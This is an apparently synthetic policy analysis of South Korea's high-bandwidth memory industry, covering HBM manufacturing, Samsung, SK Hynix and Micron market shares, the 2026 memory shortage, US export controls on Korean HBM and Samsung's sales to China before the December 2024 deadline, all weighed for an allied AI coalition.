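# South Korea's memory-chip leverage and China exposure as a member of an allied AI coalition

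## High-bandwidth memory, its Korean makers and the coalitions at issue

Two South Korean companies, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the very fast memory that sits beside the processor in the chips that train and run advanced AI. Both run large memory plants in China, sell to Chinese customers and rely on American manufacturing equipment, so Washington and Beijing can each do them serious damage. Since 2022 the United States has tried to organise friendly states around the supply of advanced chips, and some policy researchers want such states to go further and develop advanced AI together. South Korea's memory industry makes it a natural candidate for either kind of group, though its business in China is the main reason for doubt.

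### DRAM, NAND and HBM

Most memory chips are either DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) or NAND flash. DRAM holds the data that a processor is using. It stores each bit as an electric charge in a microscopic capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it constantly and loses its contents without power. NAND is slower but keeps its contents without power, so it is used for storage in phones and data-centre drives. According to SK Hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its New York share listing, the two are made by much the same process, except that NAND needs no capacitors. HBM consists only of DRAM, so a fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers) equipped for NAND adds nothing to the supply of HBM. This matters for the Korean plants in China, some of which make DRAM and others NAND.

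AI processors need HBM because they can process data much faster than ordinary DRAM can deliver it. For every new token (a word or part of a word) that a language model writes, the processor has to read the model's weights, the numerical values set in training, from memory. It also reads a stored record of the conversation so far, which grows with each token. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) reports that Nvidia's H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, readable at 3 terabytes per second. Reading all of it once takes about 27 milliseconds, so a model that fills the memory needs at least that long to add a token to any conversation. Faster memory would reduce this time, but extra computing circuits would not.

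HBM gets most of this speed from its large number of data pins. The bandwidth of one stack, as the industry calls a finished HBM unit, is the number of pins multiplied by the bits per second each carries, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. Samsung (2026) lists its HBM4, the newest generation in mass production, with 2,048 pins running at 11.7 gigabits per second, and a maximum of 13. That gives 3.0 terabytes per second, or 3.3 at the maximum. The previous generation, HBM3E, has 1,024 pins running at no more than 9.6 gigabits per second, or about 1.2 terabytes per second in total, so most of the gain comes from doubling the pins.

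### How a stack is made

HBM is built the way it is because so many connections will not fit on the edge of an ordinary chip or across an ordinary circuit board. Manufacturers start with DRAM wafers, which take about 700 process steps to make. HBM adds about 19 more, according to *HBM*, by the American equipment maker Applied Materials. On the front of the wafer, machines etch narrow holes into the silicon, line them with insulator and fill them with metal to form vertical wires called through-silicon vias. The manufacturer then turns the wafer over, grinds the back down until the ends of the vias show, and adds microscopic metal bumps so that each die (a single chip cut from the wafer) can connect to the dies above and below it.

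The manufacturer then stacks 8, 12 or 16 DRAM dies on a base die, which connects the stack to the processor. An HBM4 stack contains more than 20,000 vias, according to figures SK Hynix presented at the Hot Chips engineering conference and reported in ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The finished stack is 0.775 millimetres high because it has to match the height of the processor next to it. Adding dies therefore means thinning every die, and thin dies warp and break. To join the dies, SK Hynix melts all the bumps in the stack at once and then fills the gaps with a liquid that hardens, while Samsung and Micron, the American maker, bond each layer separately with heat and pressure through a film.

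The base die is changing with HBM4. Samsung builds its version in its own advanced logic process, the kind of production line that makes processors. SK Hynix, Korea's leading supplier, works with the Taiwanese contract chipmaker TSMC, as TrendForce notes from Korean press reports, so its stacks are partly Taiwanese. Micron reportedly uses its own DRAM-based design, according to Nation Thailand's *Samsung wins ‘world’s first’ battle in HBM4 race*.

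Small failure rates compound as more dies are stacked. Patel and colleagues give a simplified formula in which a stack with *n* bonds is intact with probability *pⁿ* if each bond succeeds with probability *p*. At 99 percent per bond, the yield is 92 percent for eight DRAM dies on a base die, 89 percent for twelve and 85 percent for sixteen, and one failure can waste every good die in the stack. Real yields fall faster because slight unevenness that is harmless in one layer adds up over many. Patel and colleagues think the losses are worse at the wafer stage, before stacking. The vias have to carry enough power to the top of the stack, and each company keeps its via layout secret.

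The last step is packaging, which places the processor and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin sheet, usually of silicon, with very fine wiring. Each HBM3E stack needs more than a thousand wires to the processor, and only an interposer can fit them that densely. TSMC's version, CoWoS, is the standard for AI chips. The stacks have to sit directly against the processor, and only two of its four edges are free for them, which is one reason designers build memory upwards. SK Hynix tests every stack before packaging because a bad one would waste costly space on the interposer.

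Few companies can do all this. A newcomer has to be a competitive DRAM maker first, and three firms take more than 90 percent of DRAM revenue. New fabs are also expensive. SK Hynix expects to spend 9.4 trillion won, about $6.2 billion, on the first phase of one in Yongin, before buying any equipment for it. Customers then put each new product through long qualification tests. The specialised tools can also come from a single supplier. Patel and colleagues describe a dispute in April 2025 between SK Hynix and Hanmi, a Korean company that had supplied all of its bonding machines for HBM. Hanmi withdrew its service engineers after SK Hynix placed a large order with a rival. SK Hynix, which they estimate was weeks or months from being unable to ship, placed a small order with Hanmi to get the engineers back. A large share of the HBM market does not protect a company from a supplier it depends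 on, and both Korean makers depend on the United States in a similar way.

### Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron

SK Hynix leads the market, with 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 33 percent for Samsung and 18 percent for Micron (Jie, 2026, *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*). The company began in 1983 as Hyundai Electronics. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, the Korean government pressed chipmakers to merge, and the merger left the company so indebted that creditors and the state had to rescue it (Gordon, 2026, *How SK Hynix just pulled off the second-largest U.S. share sale*). SK Group, South Korea's second-largest conglomerate, bought it in 2012. A year later, SK Hynix and the American designer AMD produced the first HBM chip. Demand for HBM was low at the time, and Gordon attributes the company's lead to its decision to keep investing until AI developers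 needed the product.

Samsung, the broader company, has one of the largest DRAM capacities in the industry and a foundry business that makes processors for outside customers, so it can make its own base dies. It fell behind in the HBM3 and HBM3E generations, when SK Hynix became a key supplier to Nvidia, and began mass production of HBM4 in February 2026. According to Gordon, the two companies make up more than half the value of South Korea's main stock index. A foreign government that acts against them is therefore also acting against the Korean economy, which any Korean president has to take into account.

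Micron, based in Boise, Idaho, is the third maker and the only American one. It never sold standard HBM3 and entered the current market with HBM3E. Because of Micron, the United States does not depend on Korea for every stack, but an American-owned company does not necessarily produce in America. Micron's *Corporate profile* lists plants in Japan and India as well as in Idaho and Virginia.

### Where an AI accelerator comes from

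Several countries contribute to making an AI accelerator, a processor built for training and running AI models. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design most of the accelerators used outside China. TSMC manufactures the processor dies, chiefly in Taiwan, and does most of the packaging there as well. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes mainly from Korea. Much of the key machinery in the fabs comes from a small group of firms in the Netherlands, the United States and Japan. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites an estimate by the analyst Dylan Patel that HBM accounts for roughly half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip. Packaging lines in Taiwan would soon run short of HBM stacks if Korean deliveries stopped, and Korean stacks would have few processors to go with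 if TSMC stopped production.

### How US export controls apply to Korean chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. It decides which products need a licence for which destinations, and it keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exporters need a licence to ship controlled items. Some controls cover a whole country, while others depend on the buyer or the intended use. A licence requirement is formally short of a ban, and its effect depends on how BIS reviews applications. For some exports, including advanced HBM for China under a December 2024 rule, the stated policy is a "presumption of denial", which means applicants should expect refusal.

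The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can regulate chips from a Korean factory under a family of regulations called the foreign direct product rules. Goods made abroad with American technology may still fall under American export law, according to the bureau's *Foreign Direct Product Rules*. The version for companies on the Entity List applies to products bound for a company that BIS has singled out. Such a product is covered if it derives directly from specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant, or a major piece of equipment in a plant, that itself derives from such technology or software.

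CSIS points out that Samsung and SK Hynix use American tools to make all of their chips. This is the legal basis for American controls on their HBM. A stack can therefore need an American licence even if a Korean company designs it, builds it in Korea and sells it directly to a Chinese buyer. BIS had used the same method in August 2020, when it extended its controls on Huawei, the Chinese technology company, to foreign products made with American technology. SK Hynix suspended its sales to Huawei the following month. A Korean company that ignored such a rule would risk American penalties and, in the worst case, losing access to equipment its fabs cannot do without.

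American law restricts both what the two Korean companies may sell to China and what equipment they may install in their own plants there. SK Hynix, for example, needs American permission to supply its Chinese fabs with American equipment, and for 2026 it holds a one-year licence. The United States therefore already holds some of the power that Korea's share of HBM might seem to give Korea, which makes it harder to estimate what Korean membership would add to a coalition.

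### Two kinds of allied coalition

"Allied AI coalition" can mean two different things. The weaker is a supply-chain pact, whose members agree to coordinate on chips, materials and equipment, to warn one another of shortages, and perhaps to align their export controls. Examples are Chip 4, the semiconductor partnership that the United States proposed to South Korea, Japan and Taiwan in 2022, and Pax Silica, the later US-led arrangement that South Korea signed. Each government in such a pact keeps its own AI programme, and companies can still sell to any customer the law allows.

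The stronger kind of coalition is a joint project to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Governments would pool accelerators, electricity, money and researchers, train models together and share control of the result. A member would need far more trust from the others than a supplier does, because it might hold copies of the model weights, know the project's security arrangements and vote on its next steps. A full member that yielded to foreign pressure could delay deliveries, as a supplier can, and could also pass on secrets or block a decision.

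The question is whether South Korea's contribution to such a coalition outweighs the risks from its ties to China. It has six parts that people often conflate. Supply is the computing power that Korean memory makes possible for the coalition, and denial is how far Korean cooperation keeps memory and know-how from China. Exposure is what Korea and its companies stand to lose if another government acts against them. Bargaining power is the ability to change another party's decision by credibly threatening to withhold something or by offering to provide it. A large market share does not guarantee bargaining power, since Korea would lose its best customers if it stopped selling HBM. Commitment is what Korea has bound itself to do, and political reliability is whether the policy would survive a change of president.

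American companies already buy Korean HBM, and American law already restricts its sale to China. Neither depends on Korean membership in a joint project. The case for full membership therefore depends on what it would add, such as priority in a shortage or tighter protection of know-how. The case against it depends on whether China could use Korean companies' plants and sales there to influence the Korean government, which would have a vote in the project.

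## What Korean memory supplies to allied AI computing

Korean memory is valuable to a coalition because the allies would lose a large amount of AI computing without it. When an accelerator runs a language model, memory often limits it more than arithmetic does, and few memory stacks come from outside South Korea.

### How bandwidth limits a language model

A language model answers a request in two phases. During prefill, the accelerator processes the whole prompt at once and uses each weight for many tokens, so its arithmetic speed is usually the limit. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time and must fetch the weights from memory again for each one. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe decode as inherently memory-bound. They add that memory bandwidth is falling further behind arithmetic speed,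 with Nvidia's processors gaining 80-fold in 64-bit arithmetic speed between 2012 and 2022 but only 17-fold in memory bandwidth.

Memory bandwidth limits training less than it limits text generation, because training resembles prefill. But every training accelerator still needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises on tasks, requires the model to generate a lot of text. A coalition that trained frontier models and ran them for millions of users would need bandwidth for both.

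An HBM4 stack has 2,048 pins, each with a standard speed of 8 gigabits (1 gigabyte) per second, so it delivers 2,048 gigabytes per second. Samsung's faster version runs at 11.7 gigabits per second per pin and delivers 46 percent more.

Bandwidth limits how fast a model can write. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives the usual approximation for the time one decode step takes, (*W* + *K*) ÷ *B*, where *W* is the volume of weights the processor reads, *K* is the stored record of the conversation (the cache) and *B* is the peak bandwidth. Nvidia's Rubin has 288 gigabytes of memory and 19.2 terabytes per second of bandwidth. If it runs a model that reads 200 gigabytes of weights at each step and keeps 2 gigabytes of cache per conversation, a step with one conversation takes 202 ÷ 19,200 seconds, or 10.5 milliseconds, and the model can write at most 95 tokens per second.

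Operators get more out of the same hardware by serving many conversations together, because one reading of the weights then serves all of them. With 40 conversations, the accelerator reads 280 gigabytes per step. Each user gets at most 69 tokens per second, but the total rises to about 2,700. The bandwidth of the memory stacks still limits how fast the accelerator can serve users, because each conversation has its own cache. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that reading these caches stays bandwidth-bound however many conversations run at once. The stacks' capacity also limits how many users the accelerator can serve, and in this example the memory fills up at 44 conversations.

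Real systems can fall well below the ceiling the formula gives. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* reports measurements on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters serving a single user, as in a robot. Nvidia's H100 reached only 27 percent of its peak bandwidth, because it spent much of the time waiting for the host processor to launch the next operation. The cheaper and slower L4 reached 81 percent. Better HBM would do little to speed up such uses. In data centres, accelerators running large models have much more data to read at each step, so these delays should matter less.

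### The stacks in one Vera Rubin rack

Nvidia's current flagship system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 Rubin accelerators. Nvidia's product page lists 288 gigabytes of HBM4 per accelerator and 20.7 terabytes per rack. Ma and Patterson count eight memory stacks per accelerator, and Nvidia's technical description specifies twelve DRAM dies per stack. Each stack therefore holds 36 gigabytes, or 3 gigabytes per die, and a rack contains 576 stacks with a total of 6,912 dies.

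Larger installations need hundreds of thousands of memory stacks. Nvidia estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 Rubin accelerators, which need 320,000 stacks at eight per accelerator. The company is also working with Noetra, a Japanese firm, on a national AI facility backed by the Japanese government. The facility's 27,500 Rubin accelerators need 220,000 stacks, most of which will have to come from Korea.

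The rack's 36 central processors, which direct the accelerators, also use up to 54 terabytes of LPDDR5X, a low-power form of ordinary DRAM. That is 2.6 times the rack's HBM capacity, and Samsung and SK Hynix are among the main suppliers of both types of memory.

### Market shares

Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives the following shares of worldwide HBM revenue. The last column adds the two Korean companies' shares.

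| Quarter | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron | Korean total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% | 79% |
| Q3 2025 | 56% | 23% | 21% | 79% |
| Q4 2025 | 57% | 22% | 21% | 79% |
| Q1 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% | 79% |
| Q2 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% | 83% |

SK Hynix lost 14 percentage points of market share in a year and Micron lost 3, while Samsung gained 18. The change gives customers such as Nvidia more competition between suppliers, but it does almost nothing to reduce a coalition's dependence on one country. South Korea's combined share even rose slightly in the last quarter.

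Samsung may have taken the lead since then. Kwon (2026), in *Samsung Electronics expected to overtake SK hynix in third-quarter HBM revenue*, reports that the investment bank Bernstein estimated Samsung's HBM revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $8.7 billion, up 33 percent from the second, and SK Hynix's at $7.6 billion, up 11 percent. Bernstein based its estimates on Korean export statistics, and they are separate from Counterpoint's series. Its growth rates imply second-quarter revenues of about $6.5 billion for Samsung and $6.8 billion for SK Hynix, which are nearly level, while Counterpoint had SK Hynix far ahead that quarter. The difference in method could therefore explain part of Samsung's apparent move into the lead. The Swiss bank UBS expects Samsung to ship 41 percent of all HBM in 2027, measured in bits, and SK Hynix 39 percent, which would again give Korea about 80 percent.

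UBS's forecast is for volume, whereas Counterpoint's table shows revenue. A company's revenue share exceeds its unit share if its products sell for more than the average. Counting stacks can also mislead, since a stack of twelve dies holds more memory than a stack of eight. The measures have been close for HBM. SK hynix cites Counterpoint's estimate that it had 62 percent of shipments in the second quarter of 2025, when it had 64 percent of revenue. The gap may be wider now that HBM4 and the cheaper HBM3E are on sale together.

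Prices distort shares of the overall DRAM market much more. SK Hynix's share of DRAM revenue fell from 39 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 25 percent a year later, while Samsung's rose from 33 to 38 percent and Micron's from 22 to 24 percent, according to Counterpoint Research. SK Hynix's share fell because it sells relatively more HBM, and the price of ordinary DRAM rose far more than that of HBM, according to TMTPost's brief report on Micron's DRAM share. By the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix was back at 29 percent, and the two Korean companies together had 67 percent. The combined share of the three large makers has slipped from 94 percent to about 88 percent since mid-2025, mainly because of the Chinese company CXMT.

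### The race to qualify HBM4

A large factory is of little use to an HBM maker until its stacks pass the customer's tests, and Nvidia made its tests for HBM4 harder. Nvidia first advertised memory bandwidth of 13 terabytes per second for Rubin. According to the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, it then asked memory makers for pin speeds well above the HBM4 standard to catch up with a competing AMD product. The new target of 22 terabytes per second required 2.75 terabytes per second from each stack, or about 10.7 gigabits per second from each pin. SemiAnalysis expected the first deliveries to run at closer to 20 terabytes per second.

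Samsung, which had fallen behind in the two previous generations, was the first to pass qualification. It took a risk by using a newer DRAM process than its rivals, as Park (2026) recounts in *Samsung's second-quarter HBM share jumps from 21% to 33%*. SK Hynix had trouble synchronising the signals at the interface. According to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (June 2026), this delayed its mass production to the third quarter, and it moved some capacity to ordinary DRAM in the meantime. UBS had predicted that SK Hynix would supply about 70 percent of Rubin's HBM4 in 2026. Forecasts of any one company's share are evidently unreliable, because a single qualification test can overturn them.

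SemiAnalysis considered Micron effectively out of the running for Rubin, but Wccftech, a hardware news site, reports that the company has announced volume production of twelve-die HBM4 for Rubin, at up to 2.8 terabytes per second per stack. Both can be true if the volume is small, which would fit TrendForce's finding in June that most of Micron's HBM capacity was still making HBM3E. For the newest accelerators, the allies probably depend on Korea even more than the 83 percent suggests.

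Nvidia has since lowered its requirements. Amir (2026) reported the change at the end of October in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, and Nvidia's product page now lists 19.2 terabytes per second, 13 percent below the earlier target. That is 9.4 gigabits per second per pin, which more of SK Hynix's and Micron's stacks should be able to reach. Memory may not fully explain the change, since Nvidia also slowed the links between accelerators, which do not depend on HBM. Still, each Rubin will generate text more slowly than Nvidia planned.

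### The shortage of 2026

In February 2026, TrendForce forecast in *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) that HBM supply and demand would converge and the market would enter a correction, because customers had built up inventory and new AI chips were late. A severe memory shortage followed instead. Worldwide DRAM revenue rose 24.5 percent from the second quarter to the third, to more than $192 billion, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Counterpoint, whose figures appear in Phoenix New Media's *Global DRAM revenue up 369% year on year* (2026), put the increase over a year at 369 percent, although bits shipped grew by only about 4 percent, so buyers were paying several times as much for nearly the same quantity of memory.

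Ordinary DRAM, which competes with HBM for factory capacity, also became scarce. HBM revenue nearly doubled over the year, but revenue from DDR, the standard memory in servers and PCs, rose by 500 percent. Counterpoint attributes part of the demand to AI agents, which run many ordinary programs and so need more central processors. Cloud data centres now install one central processor for every two accelerators, up from one for every four. A memory maker can therefore earn well by shifting capacity away from HBM, as SK Hynix did while it waited to qualify.

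Any priority that South Korea gave a joint coalition project would have to cover ordinary DRAM as well as HBM, or the project could receive accelerators without enough memory for the servers around them. North American cloud companies already have some protection through multi-year supply contracts, and price caps in such contracts cover about half of all DRAM purchases, according to TrendForce figures in Park (2026), *Third-quarter DRAM revenue up 24.5%*. A government promise of priority would help most when a buyer has no such contract, which might well be the case for a new intergovernmental project.

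### Building accelerators without Korean HBM

Without Korean HBM, the allies could build *m* × *g* ÷ *r* times as many accelerators as they do now, where *m* is Micron's present share of HBM, *g* is the factor by which it increases its output, and *r* is the amount of HBM in each accelerator relative to today's designs. With Micron's 18 percent share from the second quarter of 2026, the results for every 100 accelerators built today are as follows.

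| Micron's output | Accelerators with today's memory | Accelerators with half the memory | Total memory bandwidth (today = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 | 36 | 18 |
| Doubled | 36 | 72 | 36 |

The allies would thus lose about four-fifths of new production at first, and almost two-thirds even after Micron doubled its output. Designers could spread the remaining stacks over more accelerators, but that would not increase total bandwidth, which limits how much text the fleet can generate. Spreading the stacks would help more with training and prefill, where arithmetic is usually the constraint.

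The calculation uses revenue as a stand-in for units, and Micron's true share of units is probably a little higher because it sells mostly HBM3E. If Korean stacks cost 25 percent more on average, Micron's share of units would be about 22 percent, and the first figure in the table would be 22 instead of 18. Rubin would do worse than the table suggests because Micron makes little HBM4. Nvidia would probably have to go back to its Blackwell accelerators, which use HBM3E. The calculation also assumes that the coalition gets all of Micron's output and that nobody has a stockpile.

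If Korean memory supply were interrupted, accelerators already in data centres would keep running. An interruption of a few months would delay the allies' expansion, while an interruption of several years would leave them with ageing accelerators as demand grew.

The result also does not measure the value of Korean membership, since Korea already supplies HBM without it. Membership is more likely to affect a smaller share of that supply. If Korean companies diverted a tenth of their HBM to other buyers, the allies would lose about 8 of every 100 new accelerators, or 3,200 of the 40,000 in a 100-megawatt data centre. A guarantee against losses of that size would be useful in a shortage, but worth far less than the 82 accelerators in the table's first row.

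Doubling Micron's HBM output would take years if it required new factories, since Counterpoint does not expect the industry's main new fabs to start production until 2028. Buying an existing building is faster. TrendForce expects a fab that Micron agreed in early 2026 to buy from the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC to contribute to DRAM supply in 2027. Micron could also convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, but it would have to add equipment to stack the chips and connect them vertically, then qualify the product. Each converted line would worsen the shortage of ordinary DRAM. Without Korea and China, the world would have only about a quarter of its present DRAM supply, judged by revenue, and AI servers would compete with phones, cars and PCs for it. In an emergency, Micron's HBM output could rise somewhat within a year, but a doubling before 2028 looks optimistic.

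### Flash and other substitutes

*Huawei, Kioxia challenge Samsung, SK hynix's HBM dominance* (Jie, 2026) reports that Kioxia, a Japanese maker of NAND flash, is working with Nvidia to move some of HBM's work to flash. Flash holds much more data than DRAM in the same space. Ma and Patterson examine a related design, high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash dies the way HBM stacks DRAM. They estimate that one stack could hold 512 gigabytes, compared with 48 for an HBM4 stack, and deliver data at the same 1.6 terabytes per second.

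High-bandwidth flash has two serious drawbacks. It takes microseconds to begin a read, compared with less than a tenth of a microsecond for DRAM, and it delivers data in blocks of about 4,000 bytes, so small reads waste most of the bandwidth. It also wears out with repeated writing. A model's weights could be stored in flash while it answers questions, because they don't change then, but the cache changes with every token and has to stay in DRAM. During training, the weights change constantly too. Ma and Patterson conclude that flash cannot replace all HBM. In the earlier example, with 200 gigabytes of weights and 80 of cache, flash could in principle hold the weights, which are more than two-thirds of the stored data. If engineers can make the technology work at scale, that would greatly reduce the coalition's need for scarce HBM stacks.

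Using flash would also leave the allies dependent on Korean companies. SanDisk, the American company that first proposed high-bandwidth flash, now develops it with SK Hynix. Ordinary flash is scarce too. Choi (2026) reports in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* that NAND flash revenue rose 23 percent in the third quarter of 2026 while the number of bits sold rose only 6 percent, and that Samsung is the largest supplier.

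Other designs split the work between different kinds of chips. Nvidia announced an accelerator for this called Rubin CPX. SemiAnalysis expected it to have 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, the memory used in graphics cards, at less than half the cost per gigabyte of HBM. Its bandwidth would be about 2 terabytes per second, a tenth of the ordinary Rubin's. That can be enough for prefill, but decode would be very slow. Like HBM, GDDR7 is a kind of DRAM that Samsung and SK Hynix make. Rubin CPX is not among the five types of rack that Nvidia now lists for the platform.

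A more radical approach uses SRAM, a very fast memory built into the processor itself. The American companies Cerebras and Groq designed chips around SRAM to avoid DRAM, but language models outgrew the space on the chips and both companies later had to add external DRAM, as Ma and Patterson recount. Nvidia now sells racks of Groq chips to use alongside Vera Rubin, and advertises that the two together produce up to 35 times more output per megawatt on trillion-parameter models. The combination may get more tokens from each HBM stack, but each Vera Rubin rack still contains 576 stacks.

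Nvidia is also considering installing less memory in Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin. Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, attributes the company's tests of smaller configurations to the HBM shortage. Nvidia originally planned up to 1 terabyte of HBM per processor, but one version being tested has only 192 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. A large model would then have to be split across about five times as many processors, which adds cost and communication between them. Li also expects the shortage to give memory suppliers more influence over the economics of AI data centres in 2027.

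These alternatives could reduce the HBM needed for a given amount of AI work, and may do so greatly over several years. None of them could replace Korean supply within months. Chinese HBM would hardly be an acceptable substitute for a coalition that wants to stay ahead of China.

### The risk of relying on factories in Korea

Having two Korean suppliers protects customers if either one fails. When SK Hynix had trouble with HBM4 in 2026, Samsung was ready to deliver, and Korea's share of the market went up. Having two suppliers protects customers much less from an event that affects the whole country.

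The production sites are close together. According to Kwon, Samsung does its final HBM packaging in South Chungcheong province, and SK Hynix makes its HBM in the neighbouring provinces of North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi. Gyeonggi surrounds Seoul and extends to the border with North Korea. The main memory fabs lie south of the capital, out of reach of most North Korean artillery but well within range of the North's missiles. A war could stop production without a direct hit on any fab, since the fabs need uninterrupted electricity, very pure water and regular deliveries of chemicals. DRAM wafers spend months in production, so even a short stoppage can ruin work in progress and reduce deliveries long afterwards.

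War is unlikely in any given year, but its consequences would be close to those in the first row of the table and could last for years. Coalition membership would do little to reduce this risk, because South Korea already has a mutual defence treaty with the United States and a treaty on AI would not move the factories.

Strikes are more likely and much less harmful. Samsung's largest union held the company's first strike in July 2024, and Samsung said production continued without disruption. Modern fabs are automated enough to run for some time with fewer people, but a long strike would eventually delay maintenance and the installation of new equipment. The present shortage makes lost output more harmful to customers, which strengthens the unions' position.

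Building outside Korea would spread the risk, and both Korean companies have plans for plants in the United States. But Micron is buying a fab in Taiwan, and TrendForce names Taiwan and Korea as the main locations for new HBM capacity. Most advanced packaging already takes place in Taiwan, so moving memory production there would leave the allies less exposed to a Korean war but more exposed to a Chinese attack on Taiwan.

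A reserve of finished HBM stacks would protect against short interruptions wherever they began. Three months of Korean HBM would cost about $16 billion, based on Bernstein's estimate of third-quarter revenue. Buying it now would take stacks from accelerators that customers are waiting for, and because designs change every year or two, the coalition would have to keep replacing old stacks.

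## Keeping Korean memory and know-how from China

South Korea can also help the allies by keeping its HBM, and the knowledge of how to make it, away from Chinese AI developers. Denying China HBM adds to the allies' own supply only during a shortage, when every stack that a Chinese company buys is one that an allied company goes without. In 2024 Samsung struggled to sell some of its HBM to Western makers of AI chips and sold millions of stacks to China instead. Those sales barely reduced the allies' computing power but provided the memory for more than a million Chinese AI chips.

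### The American rule of December 2024

American controls in 2022 and 2023 restricted sales of finished AI processors to China but left Chinese companies free to buy most HBM. Huawei could therefore fit its own Ascend accelerators with Korean memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to HBM on 2 December 2024. According to its notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024), companies had until 31 December to comply with most of the new provisions.

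BIS classifies HBM by memory bandwidth density, a stack's bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres. According to *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, by the American law firm ArentFox Schiff, exporters need a licence to send HBM with a density above 2 to China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to a buyer headquartered in one, wherever the buyer takes delivery.

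An exception covers HBM with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. CSIS gives 3.3 as the threshold for the whole rule, and in practice the ban begins there. CSIS says Chinese companies can still buy HBM2, which came out in 2016, but not HBM2E or any later generation. A current HBM3E stack delivers about 1,200 gigabytes per second, so to qualify it would have to cover more than 360 square millimetres, roughly three times its actual area.

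Even the older stacks come with conditions. The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or a close partner country. The company that designs the finished chip must buy the HBM directly from the seller, which must ship it straight to the plant that will package it. The plant then confirms in writing that it sent the finished product to that designer. CSIS adds that the buyer may not use the memory in AI chips. A separate general licence lets non-Chinese companies send HBM to China for assembly and testing if the final users are not Chinese either. Under the 2024 rule, that licence expires on 31 December 2026.

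These US controls apply to Korean stacks through the foreign direct product rule, whether or not Seoul agrees. In December 2024, CSIS listed South Korea among the chipmaking countries that had no equivalent controls on manufacturing equipment. Japan and the Netherlands had them, and BIS exempted both countries from its new foreign direct product rules for equipment. US officials told CSIS that the exemption was an incentive for Seoul to adopt similar controls. CSIS also saw a reason for Seoul not to adopt them, because China has less cause to punish Korea for a blocked sale if only American law forbids it.

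It is unclear whether Seoul has since adopted its own control on HBM. American analyses from 2025 and 2026 attribute the restriction to the US rule alone. A Korean control would be useful even if it only copied the American one, because Korean customs officers and prosecutors could enforce it on their own authority. It would also stay in force if Washington gave up its rule in a trade deal, a real possibility since Beijing has asked for that.

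### Changes to the rule since 2024

BIS changed related rules twice in 2026, but both changes mainly concern finished accelerators and the data centres that use them. In January it moved some accelerators, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China (Baker McKenzie, *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*). The exporter must show that American customers will not face shortages, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to users in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). Because the H200 comes with HBM attached, Korean memory can legally go to China inside an American accelerator, although a Chinese chip designer still cannot buy the same memory separately.

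The second change took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for accelerators sent to data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that the requirement does not cover HBM, but that BIS kept the worldwide scope of its product rule for advanced computing goods. The legal basis for controlling Korean HBM stacks therefore remains.

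### Samsung's sales before the deadline

The controls came too late to stop China from building a large reserve of HBM. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) estimates that Chinese companies acquired 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. It estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million of its stacks in the month between the rule's announcement and its compliance deadline. These are a private firm's estimates, and there is no official count to check them against.

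Huawei's main accelerator in 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses eight stacks. The table converts the estimates into numbers of chips, first assuming no losses and then assuming that one in five finished packages is faulty.

| HBM | Stacks | Ascend 910Cs, no losses | Ascend 910Cs, 80% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| All foreign HBM acquired | 13 million | 1.63 million | 1.30 million |
| Supplied directly by Samsung | 11.4 million | 1.43 million | 1.14 million |
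| Shipped by Samsung in the last month | 7 million | 880,000 | 700,000 |

Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, value the final month of legal shipments at more than $1 billion. Samsung now earns several times that from HBM in a quarter, so forgoing those sales would have cost it little by today's standards. At the time, though, Samsung had few other buyers for the stacks, and selling them was still legal. Grunewald and Akula add that Washington had signalled the controls for nine months beforehand. They recommend that BIS give almost no notice in future, even if this means consulting allies less.

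If Seoul had asked Samsung to stop shipping on the day of the announcement, China would not have received the memory for at least 700,000 accelerators. But telling a coalition member about new controls early could make the problem worse if its companies used the warning to sell faster. Consulting Seoul in advance would therefore help only if it had first agreed to freeze sales during the talks.

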